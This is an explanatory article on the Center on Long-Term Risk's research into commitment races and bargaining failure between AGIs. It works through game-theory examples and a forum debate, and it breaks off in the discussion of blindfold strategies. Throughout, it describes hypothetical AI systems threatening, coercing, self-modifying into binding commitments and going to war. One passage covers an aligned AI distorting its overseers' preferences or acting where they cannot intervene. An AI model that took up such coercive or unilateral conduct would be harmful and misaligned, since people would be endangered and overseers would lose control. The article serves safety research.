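# Bargaining failure and commitment races: research at the Center on Long-Term Risk

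## 2019: Kokotajlo's commitment races problem

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a British charity that researches the worst outcomes advanced AI could bring about. According to its *About us* page, its primary ethical concern is reducing involuntary suffering, and its staff believe that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* uses the term s-risks, short for risks of astronomical suffering, for futures that lock a significant fraction of sentient beings into intense misery. CLR's staff expected transformative AI to be the most likely route to such a future, and they spent most of their research effort on conflict between AI systems. Conflict could cause suffering largely through threats. An agent that wants a concession has reason to threaten to do whatever the other party most wants to prevent,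 and if the other party cares about sentient beings, that can mean threatening to make them suffer.

In August 2019, before he joined CLR's staff, Daniel Kokotajlo published an account of how such conflicts might start. The post, *The Commitment Races problem*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. CLR, which took its present name in 2020, hired him that year, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. He was one of its three research leads at the time of its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, and he left for the AI company OpenAI early in 2022. He has since left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. CLR's *Team* page still lists him as an adviser who works with CLR colleagues on commitment races, and CLR includes the post in its catalogue of research as Kokotajlo (2019), *The "Commitment Races" problem*.

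### Chicken

The game of Chicken can explain most of the argument. Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, the other wins. If both go straight, they crash.

The drivers face a bargaining problem, meaning that several efficient deals exist and the parties prefer different ones. A deal is efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. It is efficient for either driver to swerve while the other goes straight, but each prefers that the other swerve. The crash is a costly conflict, which is an outcome worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached.

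Now suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. This is a commitment, a step that binds an agent's later behaviour. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the other must choose between swerving and crashing, and swerves. This works only if the commitment is credible, meaning that the other party can verify it. If the other driver doesn't see the wheel thrown out, the first driver gains nothing and can no longer swerve to avoid a crash.

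### Why the first to commit gains

Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* is about "consequentialists", which he defines as agents that choose their actions entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their present options came about. Such an agent does not care, for instance, whether it faces a bad choice because somebody malicious arranged things that way. Kokotajlo narrowed the word on purpose, because if "obeying the moral law" may count as a consequence, then everyone is a consequentialist. He concedes that his definition is still somewhat fuzzy.

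He argues that agents of this kind are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they have no objection to coercion itself. He also calls them cowards, because when they face a credible threat, they compare giving in with suffering the threatened harm, and giving in is usually less bad. They ignore the fact that the other party created the predicament in order to exploit it, because that is in the past.

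Concern for the future often protects such an agent. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect further demands tomorrow, so even a pure consequentialist may refuse the schoolyard bully. Kokotajlo grants that this concern for reputation is decisive at ordinary stakes, but not when a single threat is grave enough or when reputation matters little. He also argues that repeated play does not remove the problem. He cites the folk theorem, a result in game theory that sufficiently patient players who keep meeting can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones. A player who first commits to the policy "I punish you every round until you accept the smaller share" may be able to hold the other to that share for as long as they play.

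When two such agents interact, each has a strong reason to commit before the other does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent that can do serious harm can extract concessions by credibly threatening it, unless the target has already committed to refuse. When two agents divide a pie, the first to commit to a large share leaves the other to take the remainder or nothing. The result is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done.

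Kokotajlo uses "before" to refer to the order of events in an agent's subjective timeline, not clock time. Each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own timeline, and at any point a consequentialist is, in his phrase, "cravenly submissive" to the commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose agent A binds itself on Monday and agent B binds itself on Tuesday without having heard about A. A gains no advantage from being first by the clock, because its commitment had no influence on B, and the two commitments may conflict. Suppose instead that B works out on Sunday, from what it knows of A's design, what A will commit to on Monday. Then A's commitment influences B's choice a day before A makes it. Knowing about a rival's commitment can therefore put a consequentialist at a disadvantage, so it has a reason to commit before it learns of one.

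### Updatelessness and acausal bargaining

The strongest form of commitment Kokotajlo discusses is a change in how an agent makes decisions. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information. In a game of chicken, an ordinary consequentialist swerves on seeing that the other driver has thrown out their steering wheel. An updateless driver still goes straight if "go straight whatever I see" looked like the best policy before the drive began. It could look best because other drivers who know about the policy have no reason to throw out their wheels.

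An updateless policy fixes a response to every situation the agent might meet, so Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. Consequentialists who can modify themselves therefore have an incentive to become updateless as early as possible. But real agents are not logically omniscient, so they do not immediately see everything that follows from what they know. An agent has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other agents' programs will do, before it fixes its policies. Thinking longer can improve those policies, but the agent may also learn more about other agents' commitments, which it would then submit to.

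Acausal bargaining is bargaining between agents who do not communicate and only reason about or simulate each other. Each chooses its policy based on what it infers about the other's, and a deal is a pair of policies that fit together. Kokotajlo thinks races become fiercer here because the other parties in effect observe an agent's thoughts and act on them, so the agent cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further. He makes the point briefly, as his own interpretation of a problem that Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski had already described.

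### When both commit

A commitment race can end in disaster for both sides when each agent commits without knowing about the other's commitment, like drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level ability or better) that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, because they use different formulas for a fair split. Many years later they meet, each judges the other a bully, and they go to all-out war. Both had committed themselves in self-defence, with no intention of exploiting anyone.

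A numerical example, which is not from the post, helps show why an agent might take the risk. Two agents, A and B, divide 100. Each can commit in advance to demanding 60, or stay flexible. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 40. If neither commits, they split the sum evenly. If both commit, their demands add up to 120 and they get nothing.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B commits to 60 | B stays flexible |
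|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A stays flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A can show B its commitment before B chooses, A gets 60 for certain. Suppose instead that A must choose without knowing whether B has committed, and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B committing. Committing yields 60(1 − *p*) on average and staying flexible yields 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 50 − 10*p*, so committing is better whenever *p* is below 0.2. An agent that puts the chance at 0.1 expects 54 from committing and 49 from staying flexible, so it commits. If B reasons the same way from the same estimate, both end up with nothing, and a choice that was sound *ex ante*, before either agent knew what the other had done, turns out to be ruinous *ex post*.

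Each agent gave a probability of 0.1 to a commitment the other was going to make. Accurate estimates reduce the damage but don't remove it. The game has a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others) in which each agent commits with probability 0.2. Each then estimates the other correctly, but both still commit in one case out of 25, and the average payoff is 48 each, compared with 50 each for two flexible agents.

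Greedier demands make the outcome much worse. If agents can commit to demanding 90, and a flexible agent would still accept the remaining 10, committing blind is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.8. In the corresponding equilibrium, the two agents collide 64 per cent of the time and average 18 each. This illustrates Kokotajlo's point about cowards and bullies, that the more a flexible agent will put up with, the stronger the reason to commit in the hope of meeting one.

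### Parfit's threat-fulfillers

Kokotajlo wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016. He later corrected the date to 2009, when contributors to an online forum were already arguing over who moves first when two agents simulate each other. Much of the problem's structure appears earlier, in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined people who are transparent, so that they cannot deceive one another, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of these people would gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out his threats, even at a cost to himself. The others would believe his threats and would give him the largest share of a joint benefit if he demanded it.

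In Parfit's example, two people live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, acquires a bomb that could destroy the island, and forces the other to work as a slave. The slave responds by transparently becoming a "threat-ignorer", whom it is pointless to threaten. Parfit notes that this works only because the master foolishly failed to threaten in advance that he would ignore any such change, so the order of commitments already matters in Parfit's story. The master later forgets that his former slave now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the master sets off the bomb.

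Parfit used the story to argue that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. The closer parallel with Kokotajlo is in an appendix, where Parfit asks what would happen if everyone changed. He argues that each person may do better by becoming both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, whatever the others do, but that everyone may do worse if all make the change, because each may gain less from his own change than he loses from everyone else's. The exception is a case where one person's change would cause everyone else to copy it, so that nobody would gain by going first, but Parfit thinks this unlikely in a large society. He also uses the narrow notion of consequences, as "what happens after we act", and contrasts it with moral views that also look back to entitlement and desert. Kokotajlo adds that agents have reason to bind themselves quickly,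 before they have learned enough to do it well.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a capable AGI would foresee the collision, since human readers can, and would choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent has to choose under two conflicting motives. It wants to learn and think more before doing anything drastic, but it also wants to commit while it can still influence others who may be learning about it. The second motive pushes the commitment earlier than would otherwise be best, so the agent may then be less wise than the people who now find the mistake obvious. Even an AGI wiser than its makers might make mistakes they have not anticipated. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which enlarges a pot, or taking the larger part of it and ending the game. Both do well if they keep passing, but each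 prefers to take just before the other would, and by the standard analysis the first player takes at once. He also cites his own experience as a caution. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

This reply gives a reason to expect some pressure towards early commitment, but Kokotajlo does not estimate how strong that pressure is. In the 60/40 illustration, an agent that put the probability of a rival commitment above 0.2 would wait.

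Another objection is that threats, submission to threats and costly fights are fairly rare in society today, so there is little reason to expect them among AGIs. Kokotajlo thinks this comparison understates the risk from AGIs. A person can seldom make a lifelong commitment at will, but an AGI could adopt a devastating one by altering its code. His example is Grim Trigger, the strategy of answering a single offence with permanent punishment. He expects AGIs to make credible commitments more easily than humans, and expects some of them to be harder to retaliate against than any human bully. Reputation may also restrain them less, partly because the threats can be so much worse and partly because an AGI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. People do still threaten and fight, especially under anarchy, and Kokotajlo wants AGIs to be less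 prone to this than humans are.

It is hard to dispute that software is easier to rewrite than a human character. But outside the acausal case, Kokotajlo gives almost no argument that one AGI could verify what another has written into itself, and without verification the advantage of going first disappears.

The last objection is that an AGI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other arguments of the form "do this now, before it is too late", and would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo answers that this would be nice but that nobody should count on it, and he suggests looking for other arguments of the same form that might mislead an AI. A further reply, which he does not give, is that the agent that commits at *p* = 0.1 in the illustration reasons without error. It maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and an agent that does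 this can also be highly capable at everything else.

### How sure Kokotajlo was

Kokotajlo headed the post with a warning that its claims were strong, vaguely stated and "weakly held". He did not think disastrous commitments were the default outcome. He was unsure whether the problem was a big one but thought it might be, especially if acausal trade turns out to be real. He argued that it was worth working on because the stakes were so high. For the same reason, he wrote, he would not be surprised if solving bargaining mattered even more than value alignment, the task of giving an AI the values its makers intend. In his view, if an AGI with good values got into fights with other value systems across the multiverse, people could end up wishing they had built a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal.

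Kokotajlo later edited the post's opening. Besides correcting the date, he added a note that the post had so far stood the test of time. In another note, from September 2020, he wrote that he now considered the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. He left the original warning in place and gave no new argument with the notes.

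## 2020 to 2022: Why capable and aligned AIs might still fight

In January 2020, five months after Kokotajlo's post, CLR published Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that treated commitment races as one danger among several. It focused on cooperation failure, Clifton's term for potentially catastrophic inefficiency in dealings between actors who have transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did). The term covers destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas, in which everyone would gain from mutual cooperation but each party has reason to defect. Clifton applied it to people advised by narrow but powerful AI tools as well as to autonomous agents, since both could fail in the same way.

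Clifton expected AI to change how well bargaining parties can make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and predict one another. It is unclear whether these changes make conflict more or less likely. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice the rival building a doomsday device, so transparency makes simultaneous commitments less likely. But transparency also makes the device worth building, because a country won't make concessions in response to a commitment it can't see.

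The agenda's section on credibility proposed extending game theory to agents that can alter themselves and verify each other's inner workings. It also proposed searching for peaceful bargaining mechanisms. These are sets of strategies, one for each party, that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents would prefer to strategies that lead to it. Candidates included simulated war and surrogate goals, which are added goals meant to draw threats away from what an agent originally cares about.

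### The puzzle of war

The simulated war is an answer to an old puzzle about why rational states fight. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy 0.1 of value for each side. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of that range equals the total value that fighting would destroy. As long as war destroys some value and the prize can be divided, there is a split that both sides prefer to war.

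In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations for why rational states go to war. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or the prize may be indivisible. Clifton considered indivisibility the least plausible of the three, following an argument by Robert Powell. Suppose countries A and B both want a territory, and both trust a war simulator in which A wins 60 per cent of the time. They can run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. A's expected share is then 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and both avoid the losses of a war.

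CLR returned to the question in October 2022 with a three-part sequence by Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* The second part, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, dropped Fearon's assumption that rational parties will coordinate on an efficient equilibrium if there is one. It assumed only that each agent maximises expected utility given its own beliefs, which can be wrong about what the other agent will do. This added miscoordination, which includes commitment races, to the list of causes of conflict. Clifton argued informally that, apart from a few implausible edge cases, rational agents enter costly conflict only because of private information, inability to commit, or miscoordination. The remaining possibility is that at least one agent doesn't find the conflict costly.

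### Private information

Suppose that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how strong B is. A weak B would lose a war with probability 0.6, as before, and would let A have up to 0.7. A strong B would lose with probability 0.3, so it expects 0.6 from war and would let A have no more than 0.4. B would accept a demand of 0.4 whether it is weak or strong. But if A puts the chance of a strong B at 0.2, demanding 0.7 gives A an average of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A therefore demands 0.7, and war follows whenever B is strong, although both would then have preferred any split giving A between 0.2 and 0.4.

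A strong B would like to prove its strength. In many settings, players who can prove how strong they are will do so, by what economists call the unravelling argument. The strongest reveal their strength to avoid a fight, the next strongest then do the same so that nobody mistakes them for something weaker, and so on. AIs could be much better than states at proving their strength, for instance by letting a rival inspect a copy of them.

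The argument can fail when proving one fact also reveals another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which the strong country also has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors assessing the army would also learn where the weak point is, so the strong country refuses inspection and the two countries go to war.

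DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party hands its decisions to a device that examines the other parties' devices before it reveals anything or acts. The strong country's device discloses everything only if the other country's device is committed to accepting the agreed split and not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other country. They proved that such devices can make any feasible outcome an equilibrium, including any efficient one, if it gives each party at least what it could secure while the others punished it. They also showed how to approximate the devices with computer programs that read one another.

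They presented this as an upper limit on cooperation and wrote that the systems of the time lacked the abilities it requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different parties' commitment devices may be incompatible. If the only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight is to simulate it, doing so may also require too much computation. The theorem establishes that efficient equilibria exist, usually many of them, but doesn't give the parties a way to choose one.

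### Inability to commit

Even fully informed parties may fight if neither can commit to peace. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.6 but expects B to arm, which would lower that probability to 0.2. If fighting does A damage worth 0.1 of the prize, attacking now is worth 0.5 to A, while B could offer A as little as 0.1 after arming. A therefore attacks unless B can commit to staying weak or to compensating A later. A lottery over an indivisible prize has the same problem, because the loser has no reason to honour the result.

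Software agents can cooperate in ways that people can't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the players can both cooperate if they submit programs that read each other's code. If each submits "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else. Clifton also suggested that two AGIs could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

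Clifton doubted that these abilities would arrive in time. Early AGIs might be able to start a devastating war well before they can redesign themselves or inspect a rival. An AGI that could make itself more transparent might also fall behind while doing so. Partial progress could make things worse, since a small gain in credibility may lead agents to make more threats, some of which they then carry out. Clifton reported that some of CLR's internal modelling supported this.

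### Agents that do not mind conflict

An agent might also fight because it has little to lose by its own standards. Clifton's extreme cases are pure spite, where an agent wants only to minimise another's utility, and unforgivingness, where it would rather punish forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. He thought both unlikely. Milder versions matter because they leave less room for a deal. In the territorial dispute, suppose each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. The range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, the range disappears.

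Greater capability does not solve this problem, because an agent that wants to fight has no reason to use its skill to avoid fighting. Clifton therefore proposes changes to training. If developers select whichever AI scores best relative to its rivals, an AI can gain by harming the others, much as evolution can favour spite. Developers could find and remove such training environments.

### Miscoordination

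Of the causes of conflict, miscoordination is the one that capability does least to prevent. However well agents can prove their commitments, they must sometimes make them before learning what others have committed to, as in Kokotajlo's races. Clifton suggested layers of conditional commitments as a partial remedy. If two agents' commitments clash, they switch to another bargaining procedure, and to a further one if they clash over that. He also suggested that people overseeing AIs should have a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or prevent.

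Kokotajlo had imagined two AGIs that go to war because they use different formulas for a fair split. This could happen if one used the Nash solution and the other used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both standard formulas from bargaining theory. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get if talks fail. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient deal that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

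Suppose that both parties get zero if talks fail, that party 1's utility *u*₁ can be at most 100, and that party 2's utility *u*₂ can be at most 100 − *u*₁/2. The Nash product, *u*₁(100 − *u*₁/2), is largest at *u*₁ = 100, so the Nash solution is (100, 50). Each party could gain at most 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires *u*₁ = *u*₂, which gives about (67, 67). If party 1 has committed to accept nothing below its Nash payoff, and party 2 nothing below its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff, no deal satisfies both and each gets zero. Party 1 would have received about 67 by accepting party 2's standard, and party 2 would have received 50 by accepting party 1's.

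Each party can make a reasonable, principled case for the solution that gives it the larger share. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both efficient, treat the parties impartially, and don't depend on the scale used to measure utility. Of the two, only the Nash solution ensures that removing a deal nobody chose leaves the choice unchanged, and only Kalai-Smorodinsky ensures that improving the available deals never leaves a party worse off.

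### An experiment with rival norms

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested whether learning agents run into this problem. In their simplest bargaining game, two players repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they differ, they get nothing. B gives the larger total, S is more equal, and using a shared coin toss to choose between the two outcomes maximises the Nash product. For comparison, the researchers also used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, each of which has one obvious way to cooperate.

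The researchers trained agents with two methods known to produce cooperation. The first makes each learner account for how its learning affects the other learner's. The second is a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen standard of collective welfare and punishes departures from it. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the comparison games, these pairs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, performance fell slightly when both agents followed the same welfare standard and sharply when their standards differed.

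The most detailed results come from a bargaining version of the coin game. Some coins can only be picked up by both players together, and these produce the most total reward but favour one player. Under a utilitarian standard, the players should collect only these coins, but under an inequality-averse standard, the disadvantaged player should sometimes take a coin alone. A utilitarian agent treats this as defection and punishes it. In the scores below, 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means play was optimal by at least one of the two standards. The rows show which standards one player accepts, and the columns show which the other accepts.

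| | Utilitarian only | Inequality-averse only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Mismatched standards led to a score of 0.12 in one pairing and 0.92 when the players swapped standards. A likely reason is that the standards conflict only when each player holds the one that favours it. In the other pairing, each player would accept less than its opponent would grant. Disagreement about fairness may therefore do little harm unless agents hold the standards that favour them, though a commitment race gives them a motive to adopt those standards.

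Making one agent flexible recovered most of the loss. When one agent accepted either standard and switched after recognising that its counterpart followed the other, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 or 0.69, depending on which player was flexible. But a flexible agent paired with one that accepts only the inequality-averse standard ends up following that standard. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. It recreates the incentive behind the race, because the agent that refuses to adapt gets the standard it insists on.

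These were small games, and the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards. The researchers supplied the standards and the rule for switching. In the simple B-or-S game, the researchers also discarded training runs in which a supposedly utilitarian pair learned the equal outcome. The tit-for-tat results therefore measure how badly a disagreement can go, but give little idea of how often separately trained AIs would disagree.

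### Leaving the problem to the AIs

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges argued against relying on more capable AIs to reason their way out of miscoordination. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and still came close to causing one. Torges thought that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would not have been certain to avoid it either. Intelligent agents need not agree on which division is fair, or start with the same beliefs about whether a rival is bluffing. Two AIs could try to agree on a method for settling their differences, but each method favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over the method too. Torges calls these "incompatibility problems all the way down". Clifton's layers of commitments face the same difficulty, because they help only if the agents'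 procedures match at some level.

Torges allowed that advanced AIs might reason together about which bargaining principles are acceptable. But he saw no guarantee that training would produce agents disposed to do so, and he thought earlier commitments might already have ruled it out. His evidence that separate upbringings produce different standards comes from studies of people, including studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students are usually 42 to 48 per cent, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Studies of games between people from different cultures tend to find less cooperation, but Torges considered this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it.

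Torges thought AI developers might be better placed to coordinate than their AIs, because they know less. A developer who can't tell which arrangement will favour it has little reason to hold out for a particular one, but can easily see the value of avoiding a war. He expected loss aversion to make people more willing to coordinate too. Developers could agree on compatible training methods or build one system together. In his simple model, agreement is assured when one developer moves first and the other adapts. In a close race, each may lock in its choice before seeing the other's, and they can then miscoordinate as their AIs would. His argument also weakens as developers learn more about what each arrangement would give them.

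The last part of the 2022 sequence, Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), dealt directly with aligned AIs. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its overseers want, so it should consult them before doing anything as drastic as starting a war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni described ways this could fail: a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to intervene, the AI might have unintentionally distorted their preferences, or developers might have locked in a design that cannot make the disclosures or commitments peace requires. The three authors accepted that aligned AI assistants could eventually do much of the research far faster than people, so they concluded that researchers should put off questions that can wait. They gave priority to preventing early, irreversible bargaining decisions, and also wanted to discourage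 spiteful preferences early in training, which might help even if alignment later fails.

The objection came up again in April 2026, when DiGiovanni posted *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. One commenter asked why powerful AIs would not work this out for themselves, and what tests on current models could reveal about bargaining by much stronger ones. DiGiovanni agreed that capable AIs will probably use such methods by default. But he worried that AIs or people might first make decisions that rule them out, and that general progress in AI might not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He also replied that AI safety researchers often study current models to prepare for more dangerous ones, though he did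 not expect this to persuade anyone who didn't already share CLR's priorities. The argument assumes that the stakes are high enough to make a modest chance of error worth reducing, and DiGiovanni didn't estimate that chance.

Another commenter expected smart agents with the right decision theory to solve the problem easily, by following a policy that makes threats against them pointless. DiGiovanni answered that a rival may commit to a threat before it knows that they follow such a policy.

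## 2021 to 2026: Would capable agents avoid commitment races?

In the comments under *The Commitment Races problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave the best-known statement of the idea that smart agents could make threats pointless. He wrote that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when somebody shows them an apparent commitment, and described what he would do instead.

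### Yudkowsky's acceptance rule

Yudkowsky's example is a version of the ultimatum game with 10 dollars to divide. The other player demands 6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky thinks 5 is fair, so he accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than 5 dollars on average (6 × 5/6 = 5), which is no better than asking for 5. More generally, an agent that thinks the other party's fair share is *f* accepts a larger demand *d* with probability slightly below *f*/*d*. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because this probability doesn't depend on when the demand was made.

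The rule is milder than always refusing. Against a demand for 6, refusing leaves the responder with nothing, while the rule leaves about 3.33 on average. Accepting would leave 4, so the responder loses about 0.67 on average each time the rule fails to deter someone. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would not go to war with agents who demand 6, or look for ways to threaten them in return.

More deals fail when the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks it deserves 6 and the other deserves 4. Each accepts the other's demand with probability just under 4/6, so over a third of deals fail. The table shows approximate results for other disagreements when one side makes the demand and the other applies the rule.

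| Share each side thinks it deserves | Chance of a deal | Average for the side demanding | Average for the side responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

One merit is that small disagreements do little damage. But a player who sincerely believes 6 is fair loses almost nothing by insisting on it, since demanding 4 yields 4 and demanding 6 yields just under 4 on average. Rejecting high demands more often would give that player a stronger reason to back down, but more deals would fail with anyone who didn't.

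### Agents that do not respond

Yudkowsky had a broader reason for optimism. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew everything relevant about each other would have to defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended being just as suspicious of the claim that whoever commits first gets $9 out of $10.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, answered that bargaining problems differ from the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players want mutual cooperation and only need a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, they want different deals, and being better able to carry out a deal doesn't settle which one to choose.

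He called this proposal the "Fair Policy": demand a fair share, and reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. Even if everyone agreed on what was fair, he argued, the policy would reliably prevent conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopted it, or if the other party chose its own policy in response. The second condition is odd because an agent following the Fair Policy deliberately avoids adjusting to the other party's demands, and the other party may reason the same way. If the other party expects most agents to give in to an unconditional demand, it may commit to a high one before it learns that this agent won't.

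A commenter suggested that agents might learn from experience that most others accept only fair splits. DiGiovanni replied that an agent could equally learn that some others have committed to high demands, which makes it risky to insist on fairness with everyone. He did not think hawkish commitments would be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than a high one. He expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thought people had argued for this conclusion too confidently.

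Martín Soto, another researcher in the thread, raised the related objection that Yudkowsky's rule is meant to shape the other player's incentives, but the other player can also shape his. Suppose the opponent punishes Yudkowsky according to how far his idea of a fair split is from the opponent's own. If Yudkowsky responded to incentives, he would adopt the opponent's standard. An agent therefore has to choose between shaping others' behaviour and adapting to it, and Soto saw no reason why all superintelligences would choose in compatible ways.

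Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, because they would play so that neither gained by trying. Against an opponent foolish enough to try, he would refuse every offer below 9 dollars, however sophisticated the opponent became. Soto replied that this describes a possible superintelligence but doesn't show that most would be like it. He considered it a notion of fairness in itself that a policy should never reward an opponent for becoming more sophisticated, and he saw no reason to expect most superintelligences to share it. A young superintelligence has reason to be stubborn if it believes that most others are simulating it and will adapt to whatever they find. Yudkowsky would still take a loss when he met such an agent, even with his policy.

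Yudkowsky also proposed a method for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each starts with the deal it considers fair and, if the other refuses, offers a series of alternatives. Each alternative is worse for both sides, but the agent offering it loses more than the other does. The two should eventually meet at a deal that is somewhat wasteful but better than fighting, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

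DiGiovanni accepted that this works once both sides agree to it, but doubted that both would. He imagined an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would give in if the alternative were war. The procedure would make a clash less bad for Friendly, so Clippy expects Friendly to demand more and opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify how Friendly would have behaved if Clippy had opted out. That may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

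### Whether decision theory has an answer

Updatelessness seems to offer a way to avoid making commitments early. An updateless agent can wait until it faces a threat and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to, so it doesn't have to foresee every situation while it still knows little.

When a commenter made this case, Kokotajlo answered that it is hard to say what the wiser past self is supposed to know. If it knows that threats are likely, it may decide to give in to them, and others will exploit it. If it knows too little, it will make commitments that look stupid in hindsight. He knew of several attempts to specify what it should know, and as far as he remembered, they had all failed in different ways.

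DiGiovanni granted that updatelessness could prevent some mistakes, such as a clash that occurs only because one agent had never considered the other's idea of a fair split. It doesn't help when both agents refuse to let knowledge of the other's demands influence their own. They are then back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each will go straight if it began confident enough that the other would swerve. In the earlier example with demands of 60, an updateless agent that initially put the chance of a rival commitment at 0.1 would still commit after learning that its rival had committed.

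Soto developed this point in 2024. The success of an updateless policy depends on the agent's prior, the beliefs it held before receiving its information. An agent can remain trapped by a bad prior if it refuses to revise it, but revising it makes the agent easier to influence. Soto disagreed with Yudkowsky about how likely real superintelligences are to start with priors that avoid the trap.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and thought that everyone who tried had got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai could not see how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai thought it equally plausible that the best anyone can do is race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading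 and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

### Refusing to look

Another commenter suggested that agents could refuse to observe each other's commitments. In Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold, so the opponent gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. The commenter also proposed a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. If both drivers use blindfolds and scanners, they can react to each other's driving without seeing whether a steering wheel is missing.

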